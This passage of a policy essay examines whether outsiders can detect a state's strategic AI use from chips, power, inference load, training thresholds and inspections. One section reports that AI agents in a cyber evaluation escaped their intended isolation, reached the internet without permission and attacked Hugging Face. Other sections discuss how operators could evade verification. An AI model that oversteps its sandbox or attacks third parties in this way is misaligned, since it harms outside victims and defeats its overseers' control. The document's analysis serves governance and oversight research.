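|---|---|---|
| Load a different model on chips already in use | Tens of seconds | Gao and colleagues |
| Start another copy of a model on several chips | Minutes | *MOLT* |
| Prepare a large campus for operation | 2 years | Li |
| Build the substations and power lines it needs | 5 to 10 years | Li |

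Developers already move chips between jobs during a project. In the reinforcement learning run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the split of chips between inference and training changed. If the total stayed the same, about 500 chips switched roles. The developer resized the trainer without losing training progress.

A strategic operation also needs software, data and people cleared to see the results. An intelligence agency might first want to separate its chips from the commercial network, which could take days or weeks. But it could make all these preparations in advance. A foreign intelligence service that relied on seeing construction would get its only warning when the site was built, perhaps years before anyone decided to use it strategically.

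### Capacity minus explained load

An analyst might still try to find the strategic use by subtraction:

residual = estimated capacity − load explained by known uses

Suppose a country has 2,000 EFLOP/s of capacity, with a standard error of 400, and known customers and training runs explain 1,200, with a standard error of 600. The residual is 800. If the two errors are independent, its own standard error is:

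√(400² + 600²) ≈ 720

The residual is 1.1 standard errors above zero, so the analyst can't be confident that the country has any unexplained capacity. A strategic use of 50 EFLOP/s, or about 50,000 H100s, is larger than the higher estimate for Anthropic's 30,000 research agents, but it is one-fourteenth of the standard error. To detect a use of that size at two standard errors, the analyst would need a combined error of 25 EFLOP/s or less. If the two estimates contributed equally to that error, the analyst would have to know capacity to within 0.9% and the explained load to within 1.5%.

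Even with more accurate estimates, a residual of 800 would include idle chips, reserves for busy hours and unreported research, as well as any strategic use. An operator could also run a strategic use on chips that the analyst had counted as serving customers.

Tracking changes over time is more promising. If an analyst always overestimates capacity by the same amount, subtracting one month's figure from another's removes the error. But when a country's capacity is growing fast, the growth itself is uncertain. Global Times gives China's capacity at the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOP/s. The two official figures for June 2026, 2,185 and 2,400, imply growth of about 600 or 800 in six months. The gap between these two growth estimates is four times the use that the analyst is looking for.

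The explained load also changes, and not always in line with the number of requests. *A Year in LLM Serving* found that daily requests and daily tokens followed different trends, with tokens falling more sharply near the end. An analyst who could count only requests would have overestimated the remaining load and missed some of the freed capacity.

### Would customers notice?

A diversion larger than the operator's spare capacity would leave customers with less compute. The operator might limit their use, delay a product or raise prices, and if it rented extra chips, rental prices might rise. Overloaded servers could also fail. Shortages have been common since 2025, so these signs would be ambiguous evidence of a diversion.

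In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had run out of GPUs and would have to delay GPT-4.5 for users of its cheaper subscription. The same month DeepSeek temporarily stopped selling API credit because it was short of servers, a few weeks after its R1 model became popular worldwide. In July Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers and said some were running its programming tool around the clock. Each shortage had an obvious commercial explanation.

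Outages are weaker evidence still, because many have nothing to do with capacity. OpenAI attributed a long ChatGPT outage in June 2025 to a software update that had disconnected servers from the network. Higher rental prices would not identify a secret customer either, because any customer adds to demand. Amazon raised its charge for reserved blocks of Nvidia H200 chips by about 15% in January 2026 and cited supply and demand.

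In March 2025, a new image generator in ChatGPT attracted so many users that OpenAI limited how often they could use it. Altman later said that the company had also borrowed computing capacity from research to serve customers. A strategic diversion would instead move capacity away from customers. The public learned of the shift because Altman mentioned it.

The innocent explanation appears to hold in all six episodes, though in most of them the company itself supplied it. The episodes are well known partly because the companies explained them, so they can't show how often shortages in general are innocent. An unexplained shortage at a company with falling sales and no new product would be more suspicious. Diverting 1% or 2% of capacity might never cause a shortage, especially if the operator ran the work at night.

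### What would inspectors add?

Cloud companies know much more about their customers than a foreign observer does. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what these companies already record: the hardware each customer orders and for how long, network traffic, energy use and, in some cases, how busy each chip is. The companies also have names and billing details, but not the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist worry about customers who disguise training as inference by adding fake internet traffic. A strategic user of a finished model wouldn't need that disguise, and a company helping its own government would have no reason to report the use.

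An international agreement could give outsiders better information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes that operators declare their large uses of AI chips and that inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors would also compare the declared work with all the work the chips could have done, which is called compute accounting. This is the residual method with much better data, because the inspectors would have a record of which chips were installed and measurements of how long they ran.

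One version of compute accounting converts the declared work into hours of chip time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator declares 5.2 × 10^24 operations, that work would take all of the chip-hours at 20% utilisation but only 4.8 million at 30%. The remaining 2.4 million would be enough to run 3,300 chips on something else all month, which is more than the lower estimate for Anthropic's research agents.

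Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. They propose that inspectors assume the operator is efficient, so that it can't hide work by claiming to be inefficient. An honest operator with poor software might then be unable to account for all its chips. Inspectors could offer it technical help, or check whether the chips' power use over time matches the declared work.

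Inference is easier to account for than training in one respect, because it normally doesn't involve repeating calculations to save memory, as training often does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training operator that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could still exaggerate its declared inference, for example by claiming to have processed text again when it had reused stored results. Agents send the same text many times, so this exaggeration could be large unless inspectors checked for duplicates.

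Inspectors would check declarations by rerunning a random sample of the declared work. If 1% of the declared answers were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. Sampling can't find work that the operator never declared, so Baker and colleagues combine it with compute accounting.

Repeating the work wouldn't by itself show its purpose, but inspectors would have the model, the prompt and the answer, which they could check against a rule about permitted uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a related check on whether a deployed model has safeguards against certain uses, such as military ones. Either check requires governments to agree on which uses are forbidden, and intelligence agencies are unlikely to welcome either one.

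The technical requirements are also demanding. Inspectors would need trustworthy meters, protection against tampering, stored records of prompts and answers, and a secure group of chips to rerun the work without exposing the operator's secrets. They would also have to be sure that the country had no undeclared data centres. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that operators could probably evade the chip-based and sensor-based systems until researchers made substantial progress.

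Their proposals also apply only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The month-long search for software flaws would use enough chips but for too short a time, and the mathematics search would be far too small. A lower threshold would catch more of these uses but also expose many more ordinary customers to inspection.

Baker and colleagues consider people a more readily available source of evidence. Engineers who move the chips and officials who order the move may know about a diversion that meters would not detect. An agreement could protect employees who report violations and let inspectors interview them. Without an agreement, a foreign intelligence service can still try to recruit those people or intercept their messages.

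## What has actually revealed new capabilities so far?

Since late 2023, outsiders have learned about new AI capabilities from leaks, product releases, published tests, scientific results and, once, a break-in. The table lists six cases with at least rough dates for both the capability and its discovery. Nobody has reported that a change in inference load revealed any of them.

| Capability | Existed no later than | Outsiders learned of it | Sign that told them |
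|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in OpenAI's o1 | November 2023, in an early form | November 2023 to September 2024 | Leaks, then a product release |
| Reasoning in DeepSeek's R1 | 20 November 2024, as a preview | 20 November 2024 | Product release |
| Reasoning in OpenAI's o3 | December 2024 | December 2024 | Published test |
| Cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview | First half of 2026 | First half of 2026 | Published test |
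| Cyber skills of an internal OpenAI model | 26 June 2026 | 16–21 July 2026 | Break-in at another company |
| Proofs by an unreleased OpenAI model | October 2026 | October 2026 | Published manuscripts |

Where the two dates are the same, the developer may well have had the capability earlier.

### The leaks before o1

The first public hint of o1 came about ten months before its release. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a project called Q*, citing unnamed sources. One source said the new model could solve certain mathematical problems "given vast computing resources", though only at grade-school level. This phrase came closer than anything else in the early leaks to indicating test-time scaling, but it could equally have referred to training, and it was one person's account rather than a measurement.

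Other parts of the leak were less reliable. Reuters' sources described a letter in which researchers warned OpenAI's board about the discovery, but Reuters had not seen the letter. *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, published by The Decoder, cites a source of The Verge who said the board never received such a letter. An analyst reading these reports in 2023 had no good way to tell which parts to believe.

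Two people told Reuters that in early 2024 they had seen demonstrations in which Q* answered science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could. In July, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) described an internal document about the project, by then renamed Strawberry. OpenAI wanted the model to plan ahead, do research on the web and work on long tasks. A source said the method involved a special kind of post-training, the stage after a model's main training. The article doesn't mention extra computation at run time, so readers could have learned OpenAI's goals from it, but not that the model would need more inference.

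The Information reported that OpenAI had demonstrated Strawberry to American national security officials in the summer of 2024. The model reached the public as o1 in the week of 13 September, according to The Washington Times (2024). Until then, a foreign intelligence service would have had to rely on the press and its own sources.

### Test results that arrived before the product

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, became known through test results that ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on abstract puzzles, published in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% at the lower compute setting and about 88% with roughly 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize later confirmed that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so the test revealed a capability that customers couldn't yet buy.

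The first public evidence of o3 therefore included a measure of its extra inference, but outsiders knew that figure only because the tester, ARC Prize, published it. The score may also overstate the gain in general ability, because OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

On 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1's release, DeepSeek (2024) put its own reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, online. The company claimed performance at the level of o1-preview on two mathematics tests and published a chart of scores rising as the model reasoned for longer. One outside observer, who posted *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* online the same day, had thought that Chinese companies were at least a year behind and now didn't know what to think.

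The full R1 nevertheless came as a shock in January 2025. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, told a conference that the moment was "jarring" for the company and the US government (The Washington Times, 2025). Before releasing o1, OpenAI had told senior US officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in about five, so the forecast was roughly right, but OpenAI hadn't expected a Chinese laboratory to catch up first.

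Little of that surprise was due to secrecy, because DeepSeek had published the main evidence two months earlier. Officials who had tried the preview in November would have had useful warning, although it didn't reveal everything and R1's apparently low cost was part of the shock.

In this case, the visible rise in inference came after the capability was public. DeepSeek ran short of servers only after R1 became popular. Later in 2025, Strider and SCSP's survey of Chinese data centres described an underwater facility off Hainan that could support about 7,000 conversations a second with assistants based on DeepSeek's models. This was new information about inference capacity, but the models' abilities were already well known.

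### Mythos Preview and the mathematics manuscripts

AISI's tests gave outsiders their clearest evidence of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills. Such tests measure precisely what a model can do, but they require access to the model, which a developer is unlikely to give a rival's intelligence service. AISI's second round of tests was arguably more useful as a warning, because it revealed gains in the later version that had not been announced in a product launch.

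In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematics manuscripts, including many of the Erdős solutions mentioned earlier, without releasing the model that had produced them. A proof is good evidence of capability because mathematicians, or a program such as Lean, can check it. But it is weak evidence of when the capability first appeared, since the developer may have held the result for months before publishing. It also doesn't show whether the result came from a better model or a larger inference compute budget.

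A state has less reason than a company to publish such results. For example, it might keep secret a proof that helped to break a code, and rivals would then have to infer the capability from its effects.

### An accident that exposed an unreleased model

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

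Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make the attack public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company found the intrusion by using AI to sort through its security records. The company recognised that autonomous agents were responsible but didn't know which model they were using. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one without restrictions, but the main model was neither. The security records revealed the capability within days but not its owner, and a government investigating a similar attack could easily blame the wrong country.

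OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its network. On 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files connected with the agents. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day.

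The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that only one or two agents were earlier thought to be involved. The investigators published the figure of roughly 700 on 26 August, nearly six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

OpenAI had received several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to a cyber evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation needn't stop. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to an internal server that it failed.

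That failure is the closest thing to a load signal in the six cases. But only OpenAI could see it, and the server distributed software packages, so its traffic didn't measure the work on the AI chips. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the outage didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. It took 23 days from the 27 June alert to connect the agents with Hugging Face. As in Grabo's account of Korea in 1950, the information existed, but the people in charge didn't act on it in time.

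### What have intelligence agencies admitted?

Less than three weeks before the break-in, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint warning. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June, they predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Most of the statement is advice to company leaders, such as installing security updates faster and replacing unsupported systems.

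The agencies didn't mention China or any other rival, explain what evidence had prompted the warning, or say that events had surprised them. They did write that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, but that is general advice to others. CyberScoop took the timeline to mean the time until such models are publicly available, which is plausible but more specific than the agencies' wording.

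The claim that intelligence agencies were surprised comes from the press. In the same week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* wrote that China and Japan had come closer to the American frontier "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". Axios cites unnamed officials for the view that Chinese and Japanese models help explain the agencies' urgency, but it doesn't attribute the claim about what the agencies expected to any particular official or agency. The evidence of surprise is therefore second-hand, like Mulligan's account of the government's reaction to DeepSeek.

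Axios supports its claim with public evidence. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public leaderboard and cost about a fifth as much to run. The Japanese company Sakana AI had launched Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between other companies' publicly available models, and claimed it could match Mythos. If the claim is right, Sakana achieved a large gain without training a frontier model. Much of the inference would then appear as ordinary customer traffic at the companies whose models it used.

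### No reported sign, or no sign?

The lack of reports about inference load doesn't prove that there was no visible sign. Nobody appears to have published a search for one in any of these cases, for example by comparing a developer's power use before and after it achieved the capability. An intelligence service that had done so would probably keep the result to itself. The developers could see their own load but had little reason to publish it.

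The Hugging Face attack almost certainly left no sign in satellite images or monthly power figures. If 30,000 agents ran at once, they would have needed 2 to 36 megawatts, based on the estimates in an earlier section. The higher figures are more plausible, because OpenAI reports that the agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning. But even 36 megawatts is only 1.9% of the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That capacity had roughly tripled in a year, and at the same pace it would grow by 1.9% in about six days.

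The same is probably true of the o3 test, because the 172-fold increase applied to only one set of puzzles.

The other cases remain open. OpenAI must have run many experiments between the first reports of Q* and the release of o1, but outsiders don't know how much inference they used or whether it changed the company's total load. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing how much inference its research used each month during that period. Analysts could then check whether satellite images, power records or revenue from the same months would have revealed any change. DeepSeek and Anthropic could do the same for R1 and Mythos Preview.

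Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax had trained on exchanges with Claude, mentioned earlier, also covered DeepSeek and Moonshot, and involved thousands of accounts. Anthropic could see the requests, which a satellite could not, because they passed through its own computers. If the accusation is correct, this inference traffic revealed an attempt to improve the Chinese models, but not how well it had worked.

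### The capabilities missing from the record

The table can include only capabilities that have become public, so its six cases show how those capabilities came out but not what share of all capabilities does. Leaving out capabilities that are still secret also makes discovery seem faster than it is. For example, a capability from 2025 that takes three years to leak won't enter the record until 2028.

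All six cases also come from three companies that want customers, investors or scientific prestige, and none comes from a secret state programme. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* observes that AI companies have rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but gives several reasons why that might change. A company that mainly used its best models for its own research would have less need to sell them, and it might fear theft or government intervention. Two of the six cases already involve models that OpenAI had not released.

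Government policy may add to the secrecy. Axios reports that Anthropic shut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone after the US Commerce Department put export controls on them. It suggests that other companies may become wary of showing their strongest systems. In the same month, the Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Babu, citing The Information, writes that the government would approve early customers one by one. Such arrangements let the home government learn about new capabilities earlier and leave foreign governments with fewer public signs of them.

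A secret programme can avoid product releases, outside tests and scientific papers, which leaves only people and accidents to reveal its capabilities. The essay argues that people may also reveal less, because a small team could direct thousands of AI workers whose every action the company can monitor. A human insider who spoke out might not be believed after years of exaggerated claims about AI. A commenter on the essay adds that a company could spread false leaks to make real ones less credible.

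The essay, which its author presents as speculation, also gives reasons why secrecy might not last: companies need to raise money, employees talk, and foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. The author considers a secret period of very rapid AI progress somewhat unlikely, but doesn't expect data centres to reveal one. Most of the construction would happen before the period began, and a site that served a weak public model would look much like one that ran powerful internal agents. To tell them apart, outsiders would need the same subtraction described in the previous section, which failed because the errors were too large.

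Accidents are harder to prevent than publications, but a careful operator could reduce the risk by keeping its agents off internet-connected networks. If the operator attacked someone deliberately, it would try to hide its identity.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". He offered no evidence, and his claim can't be checked against a record that includes only revealed capabilities.

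## What becomes of warning indicators tied to training runs?

As far as is publicly known, none of those six capabilities came to light because outsiders spotted a training run. Yet governments have written laws that treat large training runs as a warning sign, and some strategists would watch a rival's AI projects to decide when to sabotage them. Test-time scaling weakens both approaches because a model can improve after training ends.

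### Why governments count training compute

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so regulators looked for something they could measure in advance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that training compute became a proxy for capability because people can count it, detect it and deny it to others, and because only a few companies make the chips. Developers also know roughly how much they will use before they start, because they have to reserve the hardware. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives convenience as the main attraction, since a threshold is an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out models that deserve closer attention.

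The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

The table shows how many H100s would reach each threshold in 30 days, assuming about 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation. It includes the limits MIRI has proposed for an international agreement, as Ruiloba Portilla describes them.

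| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | H100s needed for 30 days | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's proposal: declaration, approval and oversight | 10 | 0.01 MW |
| 10^23 | MIRI's proposal: ban on larger post-training runs | 100 | 0.1 MW |
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposal: ban on larger training runs | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 10,000 | 11 MW |
| 10^26 | California and New York; formerly the US government | 100,000 | 110 MW |

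Hundreds of sites have the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, so a run just above the EU threshold would be easy to miss. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in a month requires a campus that satellites can find, though an operator willing to wait ten months could use a tenth of the chips.

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", so the developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. Most duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The US federal threshold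 ended when the government revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required companies to report their largest training runs.

The EU figure already looks old. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The Commission could change the figure but had not committed to doing so at the time.

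### What counts as training?

Much of training now consists of inference, and the laws differ in how clearly they cover it. The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The instructions on what to count don't mention reinforcement learning, but rollouts also generate training data, so the same rule should cover them. Ord likewise reads the Act as counting inference during training.

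Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's compute total explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That wording doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer might argue that compute used to generate data with a different model doesn't count.

The EU's exclusions also leave room for argument. Developers needn't count the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, public synthetic data, training separate models that score attempts, or training a "parent" model whose abilities they distil into a new one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, uses 3 × 10^24 to generate private data with it, and trains a new model from scratch on that data with 4 × 10^24. The new model's official total is 7 × 10^24, below the threshold,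 although the project used 1.6 × 10^25. If the developer had started the new model from the parent's weights, it would have had to count everything. The Commission could still designate the new model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but only if it knew about them.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate training compute. Beam's main reinforcement learning run, described earlier, used about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. An analyst who applied the Commission's formula with 40% utilisation would get about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. But if the average rollout had 100,000 tokens, generating the rollouts and training once on each would have taken only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a twelfth as much. Even with pre-training included, the total would be about half the EU threshold, so the analyst would have correctly identified a big project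 but wrongly placed it above the threshold.

None of these rules counts inference on a finished model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU, US and British approaches and found that none of the three covers it.

### Legal triggers and warning indicators

A legal threshold depends on the developer's own records. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error and expects a developer to report within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. The report can therefore be due before training ends or even starts, which gives the regulator more warning than most satellite images could.

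But these duties apply to developers that put models on the EU market. Ord concludes that a model kept inside the company escapes oversight. Ansari cites legal research finding that the Act covers systems used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but says nobody has worked out how to apply this to inference. Either way, a foreign military laboratory has no reason to report, and without revenue it wouldn't meet California's test for a large developer.

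An intelligence indicator has to work without the operator's help. It doesn't need a precise threshold, since no outsider could tell a run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP from one of 1.1 × 10^26. It is more useful to ask whether a run is much larger than any the rival has done before. The law can set its limit at 10^22 FLOP if inspectors can check the chips. But a site with 10,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in about 42 minutes, and no satellite could distinguish it from other work.

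### Ord's argument, before and after

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the best-known case that inference weakens training-compute thresholds. He published it with Forethought in February 2025 and in revised form that October with GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. Both versions give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. The model would fall below every threshold now in law, even though it performs like a model well above all of them.

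The February version includes a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, 10,000 times more inference adds 2.8 orders of magnitude, which raises 10^24 to about 6 × 10^26. Reaching the equivalent of 10^25 would take 27 times the normal inference, and 10^26 would take about 720 times. Few companies could afford that for every customer's question, but a state could afford it for a small number of important tasks.

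The October version is more cautious than the February one, though the evidence is largely the same. In February, Forethought's text said that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds. In October, Ord wrote that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on such thresholds, but added that governments need not abandon them. He reasoned that heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, and that the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute. Both versions use the same numerical example and mention that gains from inference often level off.

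Ord also considered ways to repair the thresholds. In the February version, he rejected the simplest, adding inference at deployment to the total, because a threshold is meant to identify dangerous models and this total would depend on how each user ran the model. In both versions, he discussed a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of extra inference, though this would complicate the rule. In October he added that regulators could test what models can do when given a lot of inference compute. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account.

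If inference used during training produces better training data, developers may have a reason to build larger training runs again, and those runs would be visible and count towards the thresholds. If a developer instead uses it for repeated rounds of amplification and distillation, Ord thinks outsiders might be unable to tell whether progress was accelerating, so he favours requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their plans to improve them.

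### Three gaps in rules based on training

Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi, a researcher at Inria in France, extends the argument in *The Inference Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and identifies three gaps. "Threshold decoupling" is the problem Ord describes. "Evaluation staleness" arises when a developer tests a model with one inference budget and customers later use a larger one. "Reasoning opacity" means that auditors may not see a model's reasoning, or may see a written version that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

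He proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a model allows, test dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. These measures would help a regulator, especially where the developer controls the servers. If anyone can download the model, the developer can only publish advice about budgets, which a foreign intelligence service running its own copy could ignore.

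Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of measures. He rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Regulating inference may therefore improve domestic oversight, but it wouldn't replace the training run as a sign of what a rival state is doing.

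### Does the evidence support either side?

*The Inference Gap* cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example of threshold decoupling. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold of 10^25, and it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. But o1 also reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison doesn't show that extra inference made up for less training. DeepSeek may have used its training compute more efficiently. Whatever the cause, an analyst who had waited for a Chinese training run above the EU threshold would have missed R1.

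Two other comparisons have similar problems. Caparelli Piochi cites research in which smaller models with extended reasoning beat models 14 times larger, but the larger models ran at standard settings and might have regained the lead with the same extra reasoning. Ord notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, but these are different models, so their weights differ as well as the amount of inference. The clearest comparison is still ARC Prize's test of o3 at two compute settings.

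In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and GovAI, collected further cases. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using a new method of combining its answers, performed about as well as o3-mini and other larger reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The researchers conclude that inference can narrow the gap between frontier models and those just behind them "within limits". They want to supplement the rules about training with rules about how people use models.

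The main reply to Ord is Ruiloba Portilla's finding that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. A large training run therefore remains informative, since a rival that trains a much bigger model can also add inference. Ruiloba Portilla's evidence leaves out repeated sampling with a checker, which is its most important gap.

Ruiloba Portilla's result suggests that the best model will usually be one with a lot of training. It doesn't show that a model with less training is harmless, which an intelligence analyst also needs to know. If a rival needs only enough skill to break into a particular kind of network, it may not matter that someone else's model would do better with the same number of tokens. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Ruiloba Portilla's evidence is about which models perform best, while Ord's concern is whether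 a model below the training threshold can reach a dangerous level.

Lowering the threshold would account for some extra inference, but the smaller runs it then covered would be harder to detect. By Ord's rule of thumb, a regulator who wanted to account for 100 times the normal inference would have to lower the EU threshold 25-fold, to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish such a run in 28 hours.

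### Can a state deter what it can't see?

A wrong reading would be much more dangerous if governments planned to respond with force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), loosely modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps through covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter any state from trying.

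The threat works only if rivals can see the attempt in time. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they may not. Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, since a developer can also advance through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did. A state that relied on these signs might miss a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack.

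MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects to using the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, as the red line. For deterrence to work, a state must know which step would provoke an attack, and its rivals must be able to detect that step early enough to stop what follows. The start of rapid self-improvement is hard to define and monitor, and it may leave too little time to respond. MIRI would therefore draw the line earlier, at steps that outsiders can observe.

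Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect visibility, because spies and hackers can learn about a project from its staff and communications. They add that red lines can deter without being exact, as they did in the Cold War.

Test-time scaling strengthens both objections. Apart from their experiments, AI systems that do AI research mostly run inference, and the earlier estimate for 30,000 research agents was only 2 to 36 megawatts. Outsiders might detect the experiments or the training of a successor, but by then the research could be well advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply still largely holds, because it relies on human sources and hacking rather than the size of training runs. Deterrence then depends on how good each state's espionage is, which rivals can only guess. The Q* leaks show that human sources can reveal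 a project early, but the leaks also mixed accurate information with claims nobody could confirm.

Sabotage also becomes less effective once training is over. Destroying the only site with a half-trained model could set a project back by months. The finished weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, so an operator can keep copies in many places. An attack on one data centre would reduce the operator's computing capacity but leave it with the model. A state that relied on sabotage would have a reason to strike during the training run, when it knew least about what the model could do.

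### What a training run still shows

A confirmed training run much larger than any the rival has completed is still good evidence that a better model is coming, probably within months, though the run may fail or disappoint. It does not show what the model is for.

A large run also shows how much hardware the operator has. The 100,000 H100s that can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month could switch to inference soon afterwards. Those chips are more than enough for Anthropic's 30,000 research agents or the search for software flaws, even on the higher estimates of the hardware needed.

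The absence of a large training run supports a much weaker conclusion than it once did. If an analyst has good coverage of a rival's large sites, including rented ones abroad, and sees no such run, the rival probably hasn't recently trained a new model from scratch that would beat the best existing models at equal inference compute. Even that conclusion assumes the rival has no great advantage in training efficiency.

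A warning indicator tied to training runs reveals little about what a rival can do with a model it already has, or with one it has downloaded or stolen, because the rival can get more out of that model without a new pre-training run. It could give the model more inference or a better harness, or improve it through reinforcement learning spread over several sites. Goemans and colleagues add a possibility that applies especially to states, which they call "asset gain". A government could combine an ordinary model with classified information, such as software flaws it has kept secret, and get results that the model's developer could never have tested for.

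The end of a training run is therefore a bad time for analysts to stop watching. The operator then has a finished model and idle chips, and can use the chips to improve the model's results without another run.

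## How far should a build-up of inference capacity move an analyst's estimate?

An analyst who keeps watching a rival after its training run ends will mostly see more chips, more electricity and more tokens, which ordinary commercial growth also produces. The effect of these increases on the analyst's estimate should depend on how much more likely they are if the rival is using the compute strategically than if it is not.

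### Evidence that fits every explanation

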